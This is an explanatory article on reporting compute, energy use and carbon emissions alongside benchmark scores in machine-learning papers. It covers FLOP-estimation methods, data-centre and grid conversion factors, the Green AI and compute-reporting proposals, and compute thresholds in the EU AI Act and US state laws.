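# Reporting compute, energy and carbon next to accuracy in machine-learning papers

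## Benchmark scores and the resources behind them

Machine-learning researchers compare systems by benchmark scores, which measure how well each system does on a fixed test. Researchers introducing a new system usually print its score beside those of earlier systems and count a better score as progress. Reaching that score takes chips, time, electricity and money, and generating the electricity usually emits carbon dioxide. Researchers have said much less about these resources and emissions, so a reader often cannot tell whether a system scores higher because its method is better or because its developers used more resources. Since 2019 researchers have proposed several ways of reporting resource use next to the score. They disagree about which resource to report and whether to combine it with the score into one number.

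### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of test items that a system gets right. It runs from 0 to 100%, and higher is better.

BLEU is a score for machine translation that runs from 0 to 100, with higher being better. In *Bleu*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) counted how many of the words and short runs of words in a program's output also occurred in professional translations. They lowered the score of any output shorter than the human translations, because otherwise a program could do well by printing only a few words that were likely to match.

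Elo ratings, familiar from chess, measure playing strength from the results of games. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, player A's expected score per game against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

Under the Elo formula, a player's expected score per game is 0.5 against an opponent with an equal rating, 0.75 with a lead of 191 points and 0.91 with a lead of 400. Higher ratings are better, and the scale has no maximum. A rating also depends on the choice of opponents. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a chess-playing neural network, rates a program named Matilda at 3009 from its games against one engine, Stockfish, and at 2674 from a fit to all 64,746 games between the programs.

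Cross-entropy is the usual score for a language model's basic task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its penalty is −log p, and cross-entropy is the average penalty over a text. Lower is better, but the score cannot fall to zero because ordinary text cannot be predicted perfectly. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes cross-entropy as approaching a floor called the entropy rate, which is the unpredictability inherent in the text.

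More compute, or calculation, usually improves all four. It allows a larger model that can hold more patterns, more training data, and more trial runs to find good settings. The returns diminish in a fairly regular way. Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that cross-entropy falls as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase reduces it by about the same fraction. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros found that Elo ratings in board games such as Connect Four rise by about the same number of points each time training compute doubles.

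In *Green AI* (2019), Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues described the relationship between a model's accuracy and its size as logarithmic at best, meaning that a steady gain in performance needs an exponentially larger model. Figures in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its language models, roughly fit this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy rose from 45.3% for the smallest model to 68.9% for the largest, while training time on graphics processors rose 9.3-fold. Accuracy therefore rose about 7 points per doubling of training time, a pace that cannot last because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

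The apparent returns to compute also depend on how performance is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) illustrates this with game-playing programs. In the model behind Elo ratings, a program's underlying strength can grow without limit as a power of compute, while the same program's win rate against a fixed opponent levels off just below 100%. Dividing performance by the resources used will therefore give different results for strength and win rate.

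### What the cost measures count

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. They are easy to count, and their number indicates how much memory the model needs. But Schwartz and colleagues point out that two models with the same number of parameters can require quite different amounts of computation, for instance if one is deeper and the other wider.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Here, "FLOPs" means a number of operations, and "FLOP/s" means operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed. Researchers can calculate the FLOPs of a training run from the model's design and the amount of data.

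Wall-clock time is how long a run takes from start to finish. It depends on the type and number of chips and on what else the machine is doing. GPU-hours account for the number of chips. A GPU is a graphics processor, the usual chip for this work. Ten GPUs running for a hundred hours use a thousand GPU-hours, as do a hundred running for ten hours. GPU-hours on different models of chip are still not equivalent, so *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts 4.9 million hours on AMD processors separately from 8.3 million on Nvidia ones.

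Energy is the electricity that the work consumed, measured in kilowatt-hours (kWh) or megawatt-hours (MWh, a thousand kWh). Carbon is the greenhouse gas emitted in generating that electricity, measured in grams or tonnes of CO2-equivalent, a unit that expresses other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Money usually means the rental price of the GPU-hours. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for one recent Nvidia chip, so the price of an identical run can vary twofold.

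### Training, development and inference

Each of these measures must specify which compute it covers, because a project uses compute in three ways. Training compute goes into the run that produced the final model. Development compute is everything else used in the project, including tuning, failed runs, preliminary experiments and evaluation. Inference compute is used to run the trained model to get outputs.

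Most published figures cover only the final training run. Recent work, mainly from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models in unusual detail, has made it clearer how much this leaves out. For Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours, of which 82% (6.85 million) went to development. Reporting only the final runs would understate the impact about fivefold.

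*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), by an earlier group at the institute, found a much smaller share. For that older series, development had about half the impact of training, or a third of the two combined. The 2026 paper restates this as half of the total, which makes the rise look smaller than it was. It attributes the growth to longer pipelines, because each added stage of training brings its own settings and round of experiments.

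Denain and Wu estimated from company accounts that final training runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The share of computing operations may differ from the share of spending, because chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a carefully prepared final run.

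Inference uses little electricity per request, but the total grows with the number of users. Morrison and colleagues calculated in 2025 that some of their models would have to answer a few billion requests before inference used as much electricity as training, a number that a popular service can reach in weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) attributes roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute to research and training and half to inference.

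The distinction between training and inference has also become less clear. Developers now train "reasoning" models by having them write long solutions to problems and rewarding the correct ones. Writing those solutions is inference, though it happens during training. It accounted for 87% of the energy used in the stages specific to the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. Those stages used 17 times as much energy as the matching stages for the ordinary chat version.

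### From operations to carbon

Calculating the weight of carbon from a count of operations takes four conversions. This illustration uses round numbers for a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens using chips with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s.

| Step | Calculation | Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs | Algorithm and data |
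| GPU-hours | 8.4 × 10²² ÷ (40% of 312 trillion × 3,600 seconds) | about 187,000 | Hardware, and how well the software uses it |
| Energy at the chips | 187,000 hours × 400 watts | about 75 MWh | Hardware |
| Energy of the data centre | 75 MWh × 1.1 | about 82 MWh | The building |
| Carbon, average grid | 82 MWh × 400 g/kWh | about 33 tonnes | Location |
| Carbon, hydropower | 82 MWh × 24 g/kWh | about 2 tonnes | Location |

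The 6 in the first row is the approximate number of FLOPs that training uses per parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOPs. The training software then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation and adds 4. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) writes the rule as FLOPs ≈ 6ND, for N parameters and D tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reaches this approximation by leaving out the computation that grows with the length of text the model processes at once, which is small as long as the model is large relative to that length.

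The 40% in the second row is the utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Outsiders have to guess this input more often than any other. At 33%, the same run would take about 227,000 GPU-hours, and its energy use and carbon emissions would rise in proportion.

The factor of 1.1 is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Most of the difference goes to cooling. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. The Finnish supercomputer LUMI has a reported PUE of 1.04, and the global average in 2018 was 1.58. PUE does not cover the computers' other parts, such as ordinary processors and networking, so a formula based on GPU power alone misses them. In 2026, Morrison and colleagues added a factor of 1.74 for these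 parts, which would raise the example from 82 MWh to 143 MWh.

The last conversion, from energy to carbon, uses the carbon intensity of the electricity, in grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour. This factor does not depend on the model or the chips.

The example is close to the real training run for the smallest *Llama 2* model, which also has 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. Meta reported 184,320 GPU-hours at 400 watts per GPU and emissions of 31.22 tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Those hours imply a utilisation of about 41%.

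The Allen Institute's *OLMo* (2024) shows that one training run can use less energy than another and still emit more carbon because of its location. The paper describes training a 7-billion-parameter model twice. In Australia, the Nvidia GPUs used 104 MWh, and the run emitted 70 tonnes at a carbon intensity of 610 g/kWh. At LUMI, the AMD GPUs used 135 MWh, 30% more, but the paper puts the emissions at zero because LUMI runs on hydropower.

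The OLMo researchers reported zero emissions because they accepted LUMI's own description of its power as carbon-neutral. They noted that a published estimate of 24 g/kWh for hydropower would give 3.54 tonnes instead. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025), which describes models trained on the same supercomputer, uses 4 g/kWh.

A company's electricity contracts can change its reported emissions even more. Meta reported that pretraining its Llama 4 models emitted 1,999 tons under location-based accounting, which uses the emissions of the local grid, and 0 tons under market-based accounting, which credits the company with the renewable energy it has bought. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) repeats both totals, which cover the same 7.38 million GPU-hours.

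Researchers can remove the effect of local power grids from a comparison of models' carbon emissions by using the same carbon intensity for every model. *LLaMA* (2023), the first paper in Meta's series, applies the US average of 385 g/kWh to every model in its comparison, regardless of where each was trained. Its carbon figures are therefore proportional to the energy each model used.

### How the reporting question arose

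OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in 2018, made the growth in training compute widely known. It compared well-known systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It estimated that training compute had grown 300,000-fold between the two, doubling every 3.4 months. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

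Few papers had stated their compute, so OpenAI estimated it. The analysts counted operations if a paper described the model fully, and otherwise multiplied the number of GPUs by the training time, the peak speed and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet the two methods agreed to within 10%. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to show a trend of this size but not to compare two rival systems.

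Training compute has since grown a little more slowly, but from a far higher base. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the carbon emissions and financial cost of training models for natural-language processing (NLP). They ran several published models for up to a day each, sampled the processors' power draw, and scaled up to the training times reported in the original papers. They then applied the global average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.58, which accounts for data-centre overhead, and the average carbon intensity of US electricity. They estimated that training BERT, a leading language model of the time, emitted 1,438 pounds (about 650 kilograms) of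 CO2-equivalent, which they likened to a flight across the United States.

Strubell and colleagues' most widely repeated estimate was for neural architecture search, a method in which a computer tries out thousands of network designs. They estimated that one such search emitted 626,155 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, about five times the lifetime emissions of a car including its fuel. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) later found the underlying energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. The search had raised the best BLEU score for English-to-German translation by 0.1, and Strubell and colleagues estimated that renting the compute for it would cost at least $150,000.

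They also examined the logs of one of their own projects, a prize-winning model for analysing the grammar of sentences. Training it once took 120 GPU-hours, which cost at most $175 to rent. Developing it took 4,789 jobs over 172 days and 239,942 GPU-hours, about two thousand times as many, at a cost of $103,000 to $350,000. The paper about the model could have truthfully reported the figures for a single training run without telling readers what development required.

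Strubell and colleagues asked authors to report training time, computational resources and how sensitive a model is to its settings. They wanted a standard, hardware-independent measure of training time and suggested counting operations, although their own headline results were in pounds of carbon. Schwartz and colleagues took up the operation count within weeks, in *Green AI*. Researchers have since argued for four approaches: counting operations, reporting measured energy and carbon, combining accuracy and resource use in a single score, and reporting several measures of resource use side by side.

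## The case for counting operations

In *Green AI*, Schwartz and colleagues asked authors to report the total number of floating-point operations used to produce a result. They used "Red AI" for research that improves scores by using massive computing power, and "Green AI" for research that gets new results without increasing computation. They considered Red AI valuable but too dominant, since most of the 60 conference papers they sampled aimed at accuracy. They wanted reviewers to credit efficiency as well, partly for the environment and partly so that an undergraduate with a laptop could still publish at a leading conference.

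### The cost of a result

Schwartz and colleagues summarised the cost of a published result in one relation:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

R is the result, E is the cost of processing a single example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers, and finding good ones usually means training the model many times. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so doubling one factor doubles the cost and doubling all three raises it eightfold.

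All three factors were growing at the time. Larger models raised E. The best version of the Go program AlphaGo needed 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs to play a single game. D rose from 3 billion word-pieces for BERT to 32 billion for XLNet, a language model that soon outperformed it. Automated searches raised H, and Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks in one such search.

For a language model, one token can serve as the example. E is then about 6N operations for a model with N parameters, and E × D is 6ND, the usual estimate of the compute for one training run. Multiplying by H extends the estimate to the whole project.

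Schwartz and colleagues called the relation a simplification. Some settings require more computation than others, and the formula omits the number of passes through the data. The project logs that Strubell and colleagues published indicate how large the error can be. Multiplying the 120 GPU-hours of one run by the 4,789 jobs gives an estimate of about 575,000 GPU-hours. That is 2.4 times the real total, presumably because many jobs were shorter than a full run, but it is far closer than the 120 GPU-hours of the single run.

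The same paper proposed that researchers publish a "price tag", the financial cost of developing, training and running a model. Others could then try to reach the same result for less. The tag for Grover, a text generator from the authors' institute, would have included an estimated $25,000 for training, which took two weeks on 256 of Google's TPU chips.

### Why operations rather than carbon, electricity, time or parameters

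Schwartz and colleagues argued that a fair comparison between models requires a measure that is stable across laboratories, dates and hardware. They rejected four common measures because none met that requirement.

Environmentally minded researchers want to reduce carbon emissions, but emissions depend heavily on the local electricity supply, as the two OLMo runs showed, and can vary over time even at one laboratory.

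Electricity use avoids that problem and is fairly easy to record, because many GPUs report their own consumption. But it still depends on the chip. A laboratory with more efficient hardware would report less electricity for the same model, and a reader could wrongly attribute the difference to a better method.

Elapsed time has the same weakness, and it also varies with how busy the machine is.

The number of parameters does not depend on hardware, but it is a poor guide to the amount of computation. AlexNet has more parameters than ResNet, a later and much more accurate image classifier, yet it needs far fewer operations per image. This can happen because image networks can apply the same parameters at many positions in a picture, and each use adds operations without adding parameters.

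Researchers count operations by assigning a value to addition and to multiplication, then using those two values to calculate the total for each larger step. The count is the same whichever chip runs the model. Schwartz and colleagues also described it as tied to energy use and strongly correlated with running time, although later measurements have found only a weak link with energy.

"Green AI" proposes reporting the total number of operations needed to produce a result, but its example counts only operations per image at inference. Moving from ResNet to its successor ResNeXt took almost 35% more operations and improved accuracy by 0.5%. Those counts measure only E, the computation needed to process one example, so a reader cannot tell from them how many operations it took to train or tune either model.

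Schwartz and colleagues conceded that operation counts have two limits. First, they leave out memory use, which can add to the energy and money a model requires and can prevent a researcher from running it on the available hardware. Second, two implementations of the same model can perform very different numbers of operations. Some training software, for example, discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. Repeating the whole forward calculation adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, which is a third more work.

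Schwartz and colleagues concluded that the field should credit unusually good implementations. That is reasonable, but it makes the count less stable than they suggested. A count derived from the design would be the same for both programs, but a count of the operations the chips performed would differ by a third, so authors have to state which one they are reporting.

### Compute as evidence about progress

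In *Please Report Your Compute*, Sevilla and colleagues (2023) argued for reporting the same number, but their concern was understanding and governing AI progress. They wrote that compute had become one of the best predictors of a model's performance, yet none of the award-winning papers they checked from three 2021 conferences stated it unambiguously.

If outsiders know how much compute an old system and a new one used, they can begin to distinguish gains due to better algorithms from gains due to scale. Sevilla and colleagues cited a study of progress in image classifiers that relied on a dataset of compute estimates. Epoch AI's summary of *Please Report Your Compute* lists distinguishing these gains as the first reason to report compute, before forecasting and regulation.

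The forecasting argument relies on the regular relationship between compute and scores. With enough reported pairs of compute and score, researchers could extrapolate to larger training runs, guess which new abilities might appear, and warn safety researchers in advance. The regulatory argument is that before a model exists, its developer can estimate the compute, but regulators cannot easily assess its capabilities and risks. Sevilla and colleagues called compute a "legible lever" and suggested special reviews for models above a set amount. They also said compute figures would help other researchers plan a replication and show how few organisations can afford to train the largest models.

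The link between training compute and capability has weakened since then. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) still considered training compute the best available proxy for capability before deployment, but reported that it predicts performance on individual tasks poorly. They cite a late training stage that taught the language model Tülu 405B to favour preferred answers. It took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model, yet such stages can markedly improve particular abilities. Models that reason at length before answering also gain ability from inference compute, which a training figure omits.

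These findings weaken the case for using compute to predict specific abilities. They weaken the argument about algorithms much less, because a reader would want the figures to show when a large gain came from very little extra compute.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Sevilla and colleagues recommended reporting the FLOPs of the final training run and did not accept training time and hardware alone as a substitute. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022) explains in detail the two methods OpenAI used in its 2018 analysis.

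One method is to count operations from the architecture. In a fully connected layer, each of n inputs feeds each of m outputs, which takes n × m multiplications and about as many additions, or 2nm operations. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs therefore needs about 8.4 million. Adding up the layers gives the forward pass, the calculation of an output from an input. The backward pass costs about twice as much again, as in the 6ND rule, so the total is

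training compute ≈ FLOPs per forward pass × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data.

Training a large language model that uses every parameter on every token takes roughly 6ND floating-point operations (FLOPs), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Erben and colleagues checked this estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, while a detailed calculation that allowed for the length of the training texts gave 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

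The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation.

Epoch AI applied it to Image GPT, an image-generating model from OpenAI. OpenAI had disclosed about 2,500 days of computing on Nvidia V100 chips, which have a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At an assumed utilisation of 30%, the calculation is

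2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs.

OpenAI did not report the utilisation or number format for Image GPT, and both strongly affect the compute estimate. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range of utilisation for language models. Over that range, the estimate triples, from 5.4 × 10²¹ to 1.6 × 10²² FLOPs.

The number format can matter even more, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. In Epoch AI's survey of the hardware in published papers, the average peak speed for 2021 was about 65 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and 366 trillion with 16-bit numbers. An outsider who guessed the wrong format would be off by a factor of more than five.

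Sparse models complicate the architectural method. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and sends each token through only a few of them, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. For a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for each token, and 15 trillion training tokens, N would be 20 billion.

| Parameters in the formula | Calculation | Training compute |
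|---|---|---|
| Active only (correct) | 6 × 20 billion × 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |
| All (wrong) | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |

The wrong figure is 20 times too high. The hardware method would expose the mistake. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the inflated count would imply 800% utilisation, which is impossible.

Epoch AI made both estimates for a handful of models and found that they differed by at most a factor of 1.7. It recommended the architectural method where possible, since outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. Erben and colleagues, including Sevilla, preferred the hardware method for regulation, because developers know their own utilisation and hardware records reveal less about a secret design than parameter and token counts do. They also wanted developers to report both estimates so that a regulator could investigate large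 discrepancies.

Automatic tools would make counting operations easier, but the existing ones are unreliable. Some count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two, which alone can double a result. Epoch AI found that most tools gave wrong figures when the count included the backward pass.

Operation counts can still be wrong. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), on models that make predictions from tables of data, reports that a tool called calflops omitted the matrix products in attention, the step in which a model relates parts of its input to one another. The researchers recalculated the counts for the affected runs with their own formula. The corrected counts no longer matched the compute levels at which they had planned to compare models, so they had to interpolate some of the scores.

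### The final run and the whole project

A critic of operation counts could object that the final run may be a small part of the work, as it was for Olmo 3. A team that reported only a modest final run after an enormous search for the right settings could look more efficient than a rival that had searched less.

Schwartz and colleagues addressed this with H, the number of hyperparameter experiments. They asked authors to add up the work of all these experiments and encouraged them to publish a curve of accuracy against budget. Earlier research by some of the same authors had found that which model is better can depend on how much compute is available for development. With a curve, a reader with a small budget can see which model would do best at that level.

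Epoch AI's proposal gives up this advantage. Sevilla and colleagues made the final run their main figure, though they acknowledged that including earlier experiments would be more rigorous and more difficult. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* goes further, advising against counting "tweak runs". Its reasons are that reproducing a model requires only the final version's training, and that authors seldom disclose the compute of earlier versions. These reasons are fair if the aim is to reproduce a model or plot a historical trend, but they don't help a reader who wants to know how much compute it took to discover the method.

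FLOPs allow a fuller count. A team that logs its GPU-hours can apply the hardware formula to every job, using a lower utilisation figure for experiments that leave chips idle. It can also list its runs individually, as *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) does for about 670 models, each of which took between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The paper uses FLOPs as the hardware-independent measure "most directly comparable across studies". A reader can add up all the published runs, but the compute statement gives no figure for preliminary or failed runs.

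### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to regulate models, as Sevilla and colleagues described. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and may therefore pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

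The Commission also uses a lower threshold. Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explains that the Commission presumes a model is general-purpose, and so covered by this part of the law, if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOPs and can generate text, images or video.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how to calculate the number of operations. Developers may use either the architectural or the hardware method. They must document the method, their assumptions and the uncertainty, and they should aim for an error of no more than 30% of the reported estimate.

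The assumed utilisation can affect whether a model crosses a compute threshold, as one of the European Commission's worked examples shows. An image generator with a billion parameters took 200,000 GPU-hours on chips with a peak speed of about 300 trillion FLOP/s. The Commission assumed a utilisation of 50%, which gives 1.08 × 10²³ FLOPs, just over the lower threshold. At 40%, Epoch AI's suggested default for networks other than large language models, the total would be 8.6 × 10²², just under it. Either estimate would satisfy the 30% rule if the other were the true value.

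The Commission's definition of training compute also differs from the one in *Green AI*. For models near the upper threshold, developers must include the compute spent generating private synthetic data, even for samples they later discard. They may leave out evaluations, failed experiments whose results they throw away, and exploratory research that only added to the staff's knowledge. A developer can therefore comply fully while disclosing almost nothing about H, the number of hyperparameter experiments.

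Notifying the Commission also does not give a paper's readers a compute figure, but another part of the guidelines creates a demand for public figures. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. To apply that test, the company needs to know or estimate the original figure. The guidelines set fixed fallback thresholds for companies that cannot do either.

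These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. That summer's amendments to the Act delayed rules for high-risk systems but rolled back nothing already in force, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

American state laws use compute mainly to decide which developers they cover. California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law makes companies disclose their risk-management practices and the evidence behind them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

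A rough compute figure is enough to place a model relative to most legal thresholds, and some disclosure standards require only that much precision. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what language-model developers reveal about pretraining, uses an indicator that requires compute to one significant figure, with a description of the method. A reported 2 × 10²⁵ operations could then mean anything from 1.5 to 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is too wide a range to show that one training method is 20% more efficient than another.

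There is still disagreement about where to set the thresholds. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's upper threshold to 10²⁶ FLOPs, because the current one would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former Trump administration adviser, objected on 30 November to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. Leading models now take about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times that level, and Sacks argued that the rule would burden smaller developers whose systems are far less capable.

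## The case for reporting measured energy and carbon

A rough count of operations is enough to apply a legal threshold, but not to work out how much electricity a project used or how much carbon dioxide generating that electricity emitted. Researchers concerned mainly with the climate have asked authors to report energy and carbon directly, because the emissions cause the harm.

Operation counts are a poor measure of energy use because chips also use energy to move data. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) put the energy of one access to main memory at about 6,000 times that of a 16-bit floating-point operation. A model that does less arithmetic but fetches data more often can therefore use more electricity. The paper also cites an automated search that found faster models needing 2.4 times as many operations.

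### How experiment-impact-tracker works

Henderson, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints of Machine Learning*, suspected that many researchers left out energy and carbon because the figures were hard to collect. Researchers had to record the power draw of several components with different tools and find out how the local grid generated its electricity. Henderson and colleagues wrote a program, experiment-impact-tracker, that does this automatically. A researcher adds three lines of code to an experiment, and the tracker runs in the background until the experiment ends.

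The tracker repeatedly reads the hardware's current power draw, using Intel's tools for the main processor (CPU) and memory, and Nvidia's for the GPUs. Power multiplied by time gives energy.

On a shared machine, Intel's energy readings cover all users' jobs. If two experiments running side by side each reported the processor's whole consumption, adding their figures would count that energy twice. The tracker therefore checks how much of each component the experiment's own processes are using. If they account for a quarter of the CPU's activity, the tracker assigns the experiment a quarter of the CPU's energy.

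The tracker then multiplies by the PUE to cover cooling and other data-centre overhead:

energy = PUE × Σ (p_dram × e_dram + p_cpu × e_cpu + p_gpu × e_gpu)

Each e is the energy that the memory (DRAM), CPU or GPU used, and each p is one process's share of that component's use. Σ adds up all the processes in the experiment. Suppose the memory used 1 kWh, the CPU 4 kWh and the GPU 10 kWh, and the experiment accounted for half of the memory use, a quarter of the CPU use and all of the GPU use. The experiment's share of the energy is then 0.5 + 1 + 10 = 11.5 kWh. The tracker would multiply this by the default PUE of 1.58 and report about 18.2 kWh.

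To convert energy to carbon, the tracker estimates the machine's location from its IP address and multiplies the energy by the average carbon intensity of the smallest region it has data for. For an experiment in San Francisco, it uses California's average rather than the national one. For California, the tracker can also fetch the current carbon intensity every five minutes. The state has so much solar power that an experiment there emits about a third less carbon by day than by night.

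Henderson and colleagues ended their paper with a statement generated by the tracker. Their work used 24.344 kWh of electricity and emitted 8.021 kg of CO2-equivalent, which implies an average of about 329 g/kWh. The statement also gives a social cost of $0.38, an estimate of the long-term damage from those emissions, with a range of $0 to $0.95. They suggested that every paper include such a statement, covering all experiments from development through the final run.

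### What the figures are for

Henderson and colleagues gave three reasons for reporting: awareness, incentives and cost-benefit analysis.

One argument for reporting is that researchers who never see their emissions will not try to reduce them. Henderson and colleagues supported this with studies of environmental labels and information campaigns outside machine learning. The evidence from within the field includes an anecdote in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, a 2021 paper from Patterson's group at Google and Berkeley. The paper mentions that some colleagues moved a large training job to a data centre with a smaller carbon footprint after reading early drafts.

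That is weak evidence about researchers in general. In *Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research*, Hershcovich, Bingler and colleagues (2022) favour reporting but concede that awareness alone does not change behaviour. Better evidence may come from a trial at several research organisations that would test whether measuring carbon changes behaviour. *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (2026), from a workshop on low-carbon computing, lists a talk by Bremer, van der Scheer and Lannelongue on designing the trial.

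One argument for reporting energy is that authors will use less of it if readers can see it beside the score. To show how this might work, Henderson and colleagues built a leaderboard that plots the performance of game-playing algorithms against their energy use. They compared four algorithms on the video games Pong and Breakout, and none was the most efficient on both. On Pong, PPO performed about as well as DQN but used less electricity. If each student in a class of 235 ran the algorithm five times for homework, choosing PPO over DQN would save 888 kWh, about what an American home uses in a month. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that the ranking could change with other settings.

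A cost-benefit analysis of a model's emissions requires measuring them. Henderson and colleagues measured the energy use of two English-to-French translation models and estimated the difference in emissions for a service translating 100 billion words a day. Choosing the more efficient model would save 12,768 kg of CO2-equivalent a day on Estonia's grid, which runs mainly on oil shale, or 378 kg on Quebec's hydropower. A company could weigh that saving against any loss in translation quality, but it would also need to know how much users value a BLEU point, which Henderson and colleagues left to economists.

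### The recommendations from Google

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* recommends that papers on computationally intensive models explicitly state energy use and CO2-equivalent emissions. It also recommends reporting the number of processors and the training time, because training costs money even on carbon-free electricity and cheaper training lets more people take part. It recommends that conferences reward efficiency as well as accuracy.

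Patterson's group argued that outsiders cannot reliably reconstruct these figures later. Their main example was the architecture search for which Strubell and colleagues had estimated emissions of 284 tonnes. Google's researchers had run that search, so the group could look up the details:

200 chips × 6.8 days × 24 hours × 208 watts × 1.10 (PUE) = about 7.5 MWh

7.5 MWh × 431 g/kWh = about 3.2 tonnes

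Strubell and colleagues' published estimate of the carbon emitted by Google's search for a model design was 88 times too high. Most of the error, a factor of 18.7, arose because they assumed full-size training, whereas Google had tested candidate designs on a small substitute task. The description of that task in Google's paper was easy to miss. Google's more efficient chips and data centre accounted for the remaining factor of nearly five.

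The corrected figure also changes how the search's emissions compare with the savings it led to. The search produced a more efficient design, the Evolved Transformer, and Patterson's group calculated that using it in a single later model, the chatbot Meena, saved 48.5 tonnes, about 15 times what the search emitted.

Later estimates by outsiders have sometimes been much closer. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates 15,000 tonnes for training GPT-4, against a reference estimate of 12,000 to 15,000. But for the multilingual model BLOOM, the same method gives 220 tonnes instead of 50 to 80, because it assumes the wrong location and electricity mix. A reader who has only the estimate cannot tell whether it is close.

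Researchers disagree about how much of a project to report. Henderson and colleagues wanted papers to report emissions from all experiments. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* accepts that the final run is not the only source of emissions but warns that nobody could verify what authors said about preliminary work, so it would accept a report of the final run alone, with enough detail for others to check. Such a report can omit most of a project's emissions. *BLOOM* (2022) attributes only about 37% of the project's computing emissions to the final training run, and the rest to intermediate runs, evaluation and other work. Publishing the tracker's logs would make emissions from development easier to check, although authors could still leave out some runs.

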